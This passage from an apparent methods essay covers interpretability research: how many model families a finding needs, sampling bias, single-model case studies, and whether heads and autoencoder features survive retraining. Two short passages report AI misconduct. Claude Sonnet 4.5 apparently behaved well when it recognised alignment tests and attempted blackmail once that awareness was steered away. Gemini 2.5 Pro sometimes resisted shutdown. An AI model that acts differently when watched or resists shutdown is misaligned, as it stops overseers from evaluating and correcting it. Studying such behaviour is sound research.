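Trott tried out the scheme on heads that attend to the previous token. For each head h he computed

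R(h) = average of A(i, i−1) over the tokens of a sentence from the second onwards,

where A(i, i−1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token just before it. He used sentences from ten English stories and tracked the highest-scoring head during training in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Trott found that strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every model. The heads' growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their best heads scored higher. The heads' location was much less consistent than their timing. In Pythia-14M, for example, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

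The similar timing is better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. The experiment did not test the functional axis, since Trott measured where heads attend and not what happens when they are removed. The result also supports a claim about Pythia only. Trott chose this easy case on purpose, reasoning that findings that don't carry over between retrained copies and sizes of Pythia are unlikely to carry over more broadly.

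### How many models are needed

Suppose a finding holds in every model a team tests. If a share p of all models would fail, the probability that n independently drawn models all pass is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Models tested, with no failures | Share of all models that could still fail |
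|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A finding that holds in five out of five models could still fail in almost half of all models. To claim with 95% confidence that at least nine models in ten have some mechanism, a team needs 29 successes and no failures. One failure among the 29 raises the upper bound on the share of models without the mechanism to 15%, and the team would need to test 46 models with only that one failure to bring it back to 10%.

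Refuting a general claim takes far fewer models than supporting one. One clear failure disproves the claim that a method works on all language models, provided the researchers tested the method fairly, with good settings. Ten models were therefore enough to show that DoLa does not work on every model, but ten successes would have been weak evidence that it would work on the next one.

The formula assumes each pass or fail is certain, so a team should set the passing score in advance and test each model on enough prompts to make an accidental pass unlikely. Even then, the bound applies only if the models are independent random draws from the population the claim is about.

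### Why real sets of models are not independent samples

Nobody draws language models at random. As Trott notes, developers release models for research or commercial reasons, not to cover the range of possible designs. A random draw from a public repository wouldn't solve the problem, because it would probably return many modified copies of a few popular models. *PhyloLM* (2024) puts the number of new language models on Hugging Face at a few hundred a day and notes that models tend to inherit training data or starting weights from earlier ones.

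Models from separate developers are also related, so two of them may agree because they learned from the same text or the same older model. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers train on similar collections of web text, such as Common Crawl, and that newer models learn from text that older models wrote, sometimes by design and sometimes because developers can't filter it out. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that distillation often leaves recognisable traces of the teacher in the student's output.

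It isn't clear how much of this dependence carries over to interpretability results. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, the distilled models inherited the quirk, but the tools detected it much less often in them than in their teachers. Models with related outputs can evidently differ a good deal internally, at least when their architectures differ.

For a rough idea of what dependence costs, researchers can borrow a formula from survey statistics. If each family contributes m models, and the results of two models in the same family have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth about

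n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 30 models in six families of five, with no failures. At ρ = 0 they count as 30, and the bound on the failing share is about 10%. At ρ = 0.5 they count as ten and the bound is 26%. If every family passes or fails as a block, ρ is 1, the 30 models count as six, and the bound is 39%. The formula is exact for averages and only a guide for this bound, but it shows why a study should report its number of families next to its number of models. Had function vectors worked in every model from all eight developers in Da Silva and colleagues' study, and had each developer counted as one draw, the failing share could still have been as high as 31%.

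Anthropologists have known about the same difficulty since 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies are not independent cases because they share histories and borrow from one another. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes how anthropologists, biologists and linguists dealt with it. All three groups began with balanced samples, for example by taking only one language from each family. Biologists then developed methods that keep every species and use the evolutionary tree to account for how closely they are related.

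Interpretability researchers could use either approach. Balanced samples are simpler and don't require knowing the models' full ancestry. The other approach needs a tree of how the models are related, and *PhyloLM* describes a way to build one. The method treats a piece of text as a gene and the tokens a model might produce next as variants of that gene, then applies a standard measure of genetic distance. The resulting trees recover known families, so they might also reveal relationships that developers haven't disclosed. But they are based only on outputs, so they might group models whose internals differ.

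### Dividing the work between families, models and concepts

The bound suits findings that either hold or fail. Many studies instead report an average, such as how much better a new steering method does than its baseline. How precise that average is depends on what varies between trials. If a study tests M models from F families on the same C concepts, with equally many models per family, then

variance of the mean = family variance/F + model variance/M + concept variance/C + residual variance/(M × C).

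Family variance measures how much model families differ on average, model variance measures how much models differ within a family, and concept variance measures how much concepts differ in difficulty. The residual is the remaining variation in a single trial. Testing more models does not reduce the concept term, because an unusually easy concept raises the score in all of them. Likewise, testing more models from the same families does not reduce the family term.

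As an invented case, let the score be the extra share of replies that show the concept with the new method, so 0.10 means ten more replies in every hundred. Let the standard deviations be 0.10 for families, 0.05 for models, 0.15 for concepts and 0.20 for the residual. Ten models from two families, tested on 20 concepts, give

0.0100/2 + 0.0025/10 + 0.0225/20 + 0.0400/200 = 0.006575.

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.081. About three quarters of the variance comes from the first term, which only more families can reduce.

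| Models | Families | Concepts | Trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 200 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.063 |
| 18 | 9 | 20 | 360 | 0.050 |

Using five times as many concepts barely improves precision, but spreading the same ten models over five families improves it a good deal and needs no extra trials. Testing five models from five families with 100 trials gives a more precise answer than testing ten models from two families with 1,000.

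Suppose the average gain is 0.12. With two families and 20 concepts, the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.28, so the new method might be worse than the baseline. With five families, it runs from just above zero to 0.24. If the team treated its 200 trials as independent, it would calculate a standard error of about 0.019 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.16, which is far too narrow.

These calculations assume the standard deviations are known. A real team has to estimate them, and two families provide almost no information about how much families vary. The formula also leaves out that some families may do badly on particular concepts, which would add another term, divided by F × C. The comparison also depends on the values assumed, and if families hardly differed, the extra concepts would be the better choice.

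Testing a method on more model families can take fairly little time and effort. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, tests one method on six small models from different families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Each run took between 86 and 366 seconds, with no tuning for individual families. All six models are transformers that the underlying software already supports, and the largest has 2.8 billion parameters.

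Trott considers the objection that if software can find a circuit in a few minutes, researchers could examine each new model directly and stop worrying about whether old findings carry over. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which models resemble one another to make sense of the results. Automated tools are also limited to models that researchers can open and run.

### Models that never enter the sample

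Memory often limits which models researchers can study. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB and one with 70 billion takes up 140 GB, not counting activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers and recorded the largest model in each. The gap between the models researchers study and the models developers release has grown from year to year. Studying only small models can bias results as well as narrow them. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models they tried with 13 billion parameters or more, so a team restricted to small models would have got a worse impression of the method.

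Outsiders can't read or change the activations of closed models. *Modelpedia* contains almost no findings from interventions on closed models, in contrast to open ones. A study limited to open-weight models therefore leaves out the systems behind the most popular chatbots.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. A component that matters for one token may not run for the next, so tools built for models in which every component is active need changes. None of the models in Da Silva and colleagues' study has this design. Barez and colleagues report that some methods have carried over, with varying success, to networks that aren't transformers, such as RWKV and Mamba.

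Samples can also be out of date. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared older models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with newer ones, in which groups of heads share them. Intervening on the most influential head changed the answer in 43% to 63% of cases in the older design and in 20% in the newer one. Most existing findings come from the older design and might not transfer to the newer one. However, Da Silva and colleagues found no such pattern in how well steering worked, and researchers have withdrawn one claim about attention type after adding more models.

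A study should list every model it considered, give the reason for each exclusion, and state whether each exclusion was decided before or after the results. The list for an invented study of 24 candidates might look like this.

| Step | Models | When the team decided |
|---|---|---|
| Considered | 24 | Before any runs |
| Closed weights | −6 | Before any runs |
| Too large for available memory | −3 | Before any runs |
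| Mixture-of-experts, not supported by the tool | −2 | Before any runs |
| Produced garbled text without steering | −1 | After the runs |
| Analysed | 12 | |

Suppose the new method wins in ten of the twelve models, or 83%. It might have won or lost on the model with garbled text, so the team should add that counting that model would give 77% with a loss or 85% with a win. Because the team couldn't run eleven models, it should limit its claim to open transformers that aren't mixtures of experts and that fit in its available memory.

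Szablewski and colleagues give a good example of a justified exclusion. They dropped the OLMo submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could often guess the quirk from the models' ordinary replies, which would have made a tool's success meaningless. They also dropped the matching Gemma models for consistency. Da Silva and colleagues explain that software changes kept them from running task vectors on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They add that both families followed the general trend with function vectors, so readers can judge whether the gap matters.

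### What would settle how many families are enough

The answer depends mostly on how much model families differ, and researchers don't yet have good estimates of that for probes, steering vectors or circuits. Small samples can't provide good estimates. Even if a study measured every family's average perfectly, and those averages followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation could lie anywhere in these ranges.

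| Families | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 times the estimate |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate |

A useful study would run several methods on the same concepts in about 20 model families, with at least two models from each, and publish the score for every trial. Other researchers could then draw sets of three, five or ten families from the data and check how often sets of each size led to the same conclusion as all 20. The number of families needed will probably differ between methods. A simple mechanism like attention to the previous token may need only a few, while steering methods seem to need many more. It may also be hard to find 20 reasonably unrelated families, since the 14 in Da Silva and colleagues' study came from eight developers.

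Researchers would then need to find out why families differ, which takes models trained to differ in one respect at a time, such as two models with the same architecture trained on different text. Trott hopes this work will lead to a typology that predicts which models share which mechanisms. If those predictions held for families released later, researchers could test just one or two models of each type.

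## The view that one model studied closely can be enough

A company that wants to know whether its new model is safe to release needs to examine that model, not a sample of other companies' models. Researchers who study a single model in depth argue that much of their work makes no claim about language models in general. It may concern one deployed system, show only that a mechanism can exist, or explore a network before anyone has a hypothesis to test.

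### Auditing one model

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 post from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, opens with an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. To make it less aware of the test, a team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%.

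This result depends on the range of test scenarios and the choice of vector, not on whether the same vector would work in Llama or Qwen. Several vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning the test but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, so a team that tried only one of those could have been wrongly reassured. The result also applies only to the version Anthropic audited, so a retrained model would need a new audit.

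### Showing that a mechanism exists

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the network that is easier to interpret, with 30 million features instead of neurons, and traced which features led to the answer on a given prompt. They then tested each explanation by intervening on the original model.

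The researchers traced how the model answered a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model had to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

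Lindsey and colleagues call these cases "existence proofs". If the experiments are sound, at least one language model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line, and results from other models can't change that. That one example would also refute the claim that language models only ever improvise word by word.

The researchers gained satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as "undoubtedly a biased sample". This bias does little to weaken a claim that a mechanism exists, especially as they tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing the cases, but it rules out any estimate of how common the mechanism is. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the tool may have missed it. Because the tool can miss mechanisms,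 they warn that failing to find anything dangerous would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Exploration before testing

A survey of many models can only count things that somebody has already thought of. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of articles on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. A group of researchers set out to understand the network neuron by neuron, and the journal labelled the series "early stage exploratory research".

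*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the project with examples of its findings. Some neurons respond to an edge with fine detail on one side and a smooth surface on the other, which helps the network find the outlines of objects against a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected such neurons, so they could not have included them in a list of concepts to test.

Close study also allows stronger tests of an explanation. For the neurons that detect curves, Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence. They drew artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started, and worked out the detection rule from the weights. They also set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. They argue that such claims about a network are falsifiable,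 because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

The DeepMind team is warier of open-ended exploration. It recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then checking any insight against an objective task. Nanda (2025) makes the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers on one project came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew anything about a person or place. They checked this by steering with those features, which made the model either invent facts about unfamiliar names or decline to answer simple questions about familiar ones. Lindsey's team also uses such tasks at the end of a project, but finds them less helpful along the way.

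### Whether mechanisms are universal

Studying the fruit fly taught biologists about other animals because animals share much of their biology. Olah and colleagues proposed a similar hypothesis for neural networks, which they called universality: similar features and circuits form in different models. As evidence, they reported finding curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and the hypothesis speculative.

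They also considered what would follow if universality were mostly false. If every species had completely different cell structures, biologists would study a few important species. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

If mechanisms are largely universal, researchers can study whichever model has them and is easiest to work with. Otherwise, they should study the models that people actually use. The DeepMind team leans towards studying models in use, and warns that researchers studying GPT-2 Small can easily end up describing quirks that don't generalise.

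### Circuits in Pythia across training and size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether circuits carry over from one model to another. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks: choosing the right name, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, completing a date range and making a verb agree with its noun. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

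They examined the algorithm only on the name task, where a typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". One group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice. A second group uses this to reduce a third group's attention to "John", and the third group copies "Mary" to the output. The researchers tested each step by dividing the effect of disabling the relevant heads by the effect of disabling everything that could feed into that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they remained stable after the circuit had formed.

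| Property | During training | Between model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| When the heads form | | After similar amounts of text |
| Which heads do the work | Changed, sometimes late in training | |
| Steps on the name task | Stayed the same | Similar from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Size of the circuit | Sometimes fluctuated a good deal | Tended to be larger in larger models |

In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept solving the task. A diagram that names individual heads may therefore be out of date after further training, even if the steps it shows are still correct.

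The evidence for a stable algorithm covers one simple task and 70 prompts. Tigges and colleagues did not search for circuits in the two largest Pythia models because of the compute required, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the results are specific to Pythia. Heads that suppress repeated words helped performance in Pythia but had hurt it in the original circuit, from GPT-2 Small, so their data contain one difference between model families.

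### What later comparisons found

Later work suggests that broad patterns carry over between models better than details. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models of about a billion parameters with different architectures used different circuits for the same composite tasks. A companion study of the same three model configurations found that some basic attention heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training in all of them. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found the structure of computer code in early layers of DeepSeek and late layers of Qwen. The amount of circuit sharing across programming languages differed between the two models, but the ranking was the same.

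A method can also work on other models even when its findings don't hold there. In the six-family test in *CircuitKIT*, the circuits for both tasks outperformed random ones of the same size in every family. Repeating the search with three seeds gave similar circuits, with an average overlap of 0.80 to 0.92. But these overlaps compare circuits within the same model, so they don't show that Pythia and Gemma solve a task in the same way.

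Two circuits with the same parts may run different algorithms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlapped even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and school science questions, but that circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. If unrelated tasks in one model can share components, finding the same types of head in two models is weak evidence that both run the same algorithm. The step-by-step tests that Tigges and colleagues ran on the name task are much better evidence.

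### What a fixed budget buys

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and nobody can do that for 30 models. Suppose a team has 60 working days to study refusal. It could spend all of them on Alder-8B and produce a well-tested account of how that model refuses. It could instead spend two days on each of 30 models, which would show where a standard steering vector works but probably not why it fails elsewhere.

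A mixed plan is usually better if the claim is meant to be general. The team might spend 40 days on Alder-8B, turn its explanation into one specific prediction, and spend a day testing that prediction in each of 20 other models. If the prediction holds in all 20, and they are independent random draws, then by the formula from the previous section it could still fail in up to 14% of models. Alder-8B shouldn't count as one of the 20, because the hypothesis came from studying it.

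Nobody can choose to study the strongest closed models from several companies, because each company has access only to its own models' internals. The DeepMind team attributes part of the success of Lindsey's group to being among the first to study the internals of new frontier models. Even with access, this work can take a lot of resources. When DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, they read its written reasoning instead of analyzing its activations. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority, and once they clarified this in the prompt, it always complied.

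Limited access is a good reason to accept a study of one closed model, but it doesn't justify broader claims. A company can repeat its main tests on its older models and on open ones. Lindsey and colleagues did so for one result and found that features shared between languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

### A shared benchmark as a middle course

A benchmark lets many teams test methods on the same few models, with tasks and scoring fixed in advance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where and how a model stores a particular variable. It uses four open models and a fifth that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. They mostly tested each model only on tasks it gets at least 75% right, so few tasks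 cover all four open models.

| Task in the circuit track | Open models scored |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| School science questions, easier set | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| School science questions, harder set | Llama-3.1 |
| Addition and subtraction | Llama-3.1 |

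The circuit scores start from a measure of faithfulness,

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the wrong one. For m(nothing), every component takes its value from an altered prompt. If the full model scores 4, the fully altered one −4, and the circuit 2, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. Researchers calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, so a method can't win by reporting only its most flattering size. One summary score, the circuit-model distance, is the area between f and 1, and lower is better.

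Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect or learned which connections to keep. The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, which uses a researcher's hypothesis about the variable to learn a direction. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Teams that each chose their own tests might have missed this evidence against a popular tool.

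Results on the benchmark also show that some methods work on only one model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a public competition. A method that traces whole paths through the network tied for the best circuit-model distance on GPT-2 Small, with 0.02 on the name task, and would have looked excellent in a paper that reported only that result. On Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.57, far worse than the 0.18 of a simple baseline and not much better than the 0.72 of a random circuit.

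The results still cover few models and tasks. Another team's combination of several methods did very well, but it has scores for only three of the eleven model-task pairs, all on the two smallest models. The arithmetic results come only from Llama. Mueller and colleagues chose the four models partly because they were prominent in earlier research, and accept that any such set is incomplete. Even if the four were a random sample, a method that won on all of them could still lose on 53% of models. The private test set for the name task contains new names, which guards against tuning a method to particular prompts but not against tuning it to these four models. The scores rank methods but don't measure whether the models share a circuit.

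### How to word the claim

Close study of one model is enough for a claim about that model or a claim that something exists, but researchers often word their findings as claims about models in general. Lindsey and colleagues state their limits clearly near the start, but in their discussion they write that "models" think ahead about their goals. In a shorter article for the public, Anthropic calls the poetry result, which comes from a single model, "powerful evidence" that models may think on longer horizons than one word. Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that shared features between languages are linked to a model's capability, which is a reasonable guess from two models but not much more.

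The wordings below keep each claim to its evidence. The counts in the second and fourth rows are invented.

| Claim | Suitable wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "At least one language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, can choose a rhyme before writing the line." | An error in the experiments on that model |
| One model | "Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme in advance in 61 of 100 randomly selected couplets." | A different rate on new couplets |
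| One family | "Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters use similar steps on the name task." | A Pythia model in that range that uses other steps |
| Generality | "We found advance rhyming in 27 of 30 open models from 12 developers, and tested no closed models." | A much lower rate in a fair sample of other models |

An existence claim still needs a comparison with a null, and the rate in the second row means little unless the team chose the couplets without knowing where its tool would succeed. The scope should also appear in the title and abstract, because many people read nothing else. Tigges and colleagues discuss the restriction to Pythia among their limitations, but their title refers to LLMs and their abstract doesn't mention Pythia.

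## Whether a finding survives retraining with a different random seed

A claim about Alder-8B normally applies to one set of trained weights. If the developer trained the model again on the same text with a different seed, the new model would probably perform about as well, but it might lack a circuit or feature found in the first. Researchers can rarely check this on a large model, and when a paper reports "five seeds", it often doesn't mean that the model was trained five times.

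### Three kinds of seed

A model seed sets the starting weights of the language model and usually the order of its training text. A tool seed sets the starting weights of whatever the researcher trains on top of the model, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder. A data seed determines which prompts the researcher draws.

| Seed | What changes | What stays the same | What a stable result supports |
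|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model's weights | The architecture, recipe and source of text | The finding comes from the recipe and isn't an accident of one copy |
| Tool | The probe or autoencoder | The language model | The finding doesn't depend on how the tool's training began |
| Data | The prompts | The language model and the method | The finding holds for other prompts of the same sort |

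Suppose the team trains its sentiment probe on Birch-7B five times and gets 86% accuracy each time. This agreement is almost no evidence of anything, because the usual way of fitting a linear probe has a single best solution, and every run ends up close to it. If the team drew a new sample of reviews each time, accuracy might range from 82% to 89%. Accuracy across five retrained copies of Birch-7B might vary more or less than that, and the team would have to train them to find out. A paper could describe any of these three experiments as "five seeds". The resampling that changed circuits so much in GPT-2 small and Llama used data seeds, so it is not evidence about retrained models.

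Seeds of the same kind can also control different things in different studies. The PolyPythias seeds changed both the starting weights and the training batches. The two autoencoder studies discussed below varied only the starting weights and kept the order of the training data fixed, so they may understate how much two teams' autoencoders would differ in practice.

### Attention heads in 1,210 trained models

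In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrained models develop the same attention heads. They trained 1,210 models across 26 small GPT-style architectures. They trained 24 of these architectures, which had two, four or eight layers, 50 times each. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and they trained those five times each.

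Heads have no fixed order within a layer, so the team compared them by what they attend to. For each prompt, a head produces an attention matrix, which records how much attention each token pays to itself and to every earlier token. The stability score for one head in one model, called the anchor, takes four steps:

1. Run the anchor and a refit on the same prompt, write each head's attention matrix as one long list of numbers, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap.
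2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of the refit and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result over all the other refits.

In symbols, the stability of head i is

S(i) = average over refits n of max over heads j of c(i, j, n),

where c(i, j, n) is the average cosine from step 2. A head whose best matches in three refits are 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78 has a stability of 0.70.

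In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the output. In the eight-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of between 0.4 and 0.8. When the team allowed matches across layers, the best match for most heads was still at the same depth, but heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often. This fits Trott's finding that previous-token heads moved between layers 3 and 4 in different seeds of Pythia-14M.

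Stability also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Half of the architectures used Adam and half used AdamW, which adds weight decay, a small shrinking of the weights at each step. Heads were clearly more stable with AdamW in the deeper models and in all models built only from attention layers, and the models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser. Models that perform similarly can therefore differ considerably in how reproducible their internals are.

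Bali and colleagues suspect that unchecked growth in the weights causes the instability, and they found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The optimiser experiment is better evidence for this than these correlations, because eight of the 26 reported come from two-layer models, where a correlation has only two data points and is always 1 or −1, and those for the eight-layer models range from −0.03 to −0.84. The study's claim that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers is also weakly supported, because it rests on correlations that the team calls small and somewhat noisy.

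### How much of the score is chance

The study doesn't report what score unrelated heads would get, so we can't tell whether a stability of 0.70 is high. Step 3 raises the score for unrelated heads because it keeps the best of several matches. If a head's similarity to unrelated heads averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the similarities are independent and normally distributed, the best of eight will average about 0.54 and the best of 16 about 0.58. Architectures with more heads per layer therefore have an advantage.

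Unrelated heads can also be quite similar to begin with, because attention is never negative and a short prompt has few tokens to attend to. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another that always puts all its attention on a single token. On a prompt of T tokens, their cosine similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T),

whichever tokens the second head picks. This is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from five to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall could simply be a lower chance level.

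The same problem affects the dip in the middle layers. The team measured how similar each head was to the others in its own layer and found that heads in the middle were the most distinct. If the heads in an early layer all resemble one another, any of them will find a good match in a refit. A corrected score would be

(S − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose an early layer has a stability of 0.95 and a chance level of 0.90, and a middle layer has 0.70 and 0.40. Both have a corrected score of 0.5, so the dip disappears. These figures are invented, and the real dip may well remain after correction, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

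Untrained models would make a poor null here because their heads spread attention almost evenly, so two untrained models would probably match nearly perfectly. A better null would match each anchor head with heads from a distant layer of the refits, using the same number of candidates.

### The same activations in rotated coordinates

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the residual stream's stability with centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two models represent the same prompts as similar to each other. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the scores for the heads. Centred kernel alignment also ignores rotation, so two models can score highly even if they store the same information along different directions.

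In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70M. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and applied it to another, where it reconstructed activations less accurately than always predicting their average would. He then ran a batch of text through both copies and calculated the single rotation that best aligned their activations. After that rotation, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its performance on the copy it was trained on.

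Researchers can't take a steering vector from one model and add it unchanged to a copy trained with a different seed. In the Pythia models, unrotated vectors pushed in the wrong direction. If a sentiment vector from one copy fails in another, the second may still have a sentiment direction. Researchers testing for one need to fit a rotation first, on text they don't use for the test, or build a new vector in each copy by the same method. McCann found similar rotations between checkpoints of a single training run, so a vector may also need refitting after further training. So far, this evidence comes from Pythia-70M and a two-layer toy model.

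### Two autoencoders trained on one model

Retraining an autoencoder takes much less compute than retraining the underlying language model, but the results can still differ considerably between seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the starting weights.

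An autoencoder has an encoder direction for detecting each feature and a decoder direction for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time maximizing the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

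Chance matches are much less of a concern here than with attention heads. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and the best match for a random direction among 32,000 others would have a cosine of about 0.15. A feature that passes the 0.7 threshold in both pairings has almost certainly reappeared.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the number of features unique to one of them. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder still had no match in the other eight. Shared features were easier to describe in words on average, but some of the unmatched ones were also clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in a second autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

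Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. These results come from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. An older type, which penalises the total activation instead, was more stable. Earlier studies with smaller autoencoders of this older type had found over 90% of features shared between seeds on GPT-2. Overlap between seeds was lower for larger autoencoders and increased with longer training.

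A shared seed can also make autoencoders agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they think earlier success in matching features across its layers probably depended on this. A shared seed could also explain why the best matches between decoder directions in McCann's untreated Pythia copies had an average cosine of over 0.9. If the copies differ by a random rotation, the average should be nearer 0.2, unless something such as a common starting point aligned the autoencoders.

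Paulo and Belrose's experiment supports the conclusion that one autoencoder doesn't provide a complete or unique list of a model's features. The unmatched features aren't necessarily noise, since two useful descriptions of the same activations can divide them up differently.

### Unstable features in a shared space

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what the features that fail to reappear have in common. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one of them, they calculated

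p = (number of other autoencoders with a matching feature) / 95,

where a match is a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. The researchers called a feature stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable, depending on the run.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 42% from Pythia, which came from another model, a different position in the network, and a stricter matching rule that included the encoder. They do show that some features reappear after retraining much more reliably than others, which an overall percentage doesn't show.

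Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable ones more often matched phrases like "no longer". The researchers then measured the damage from removing features, taking out four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable features still did much less harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's ability to predict the next token.

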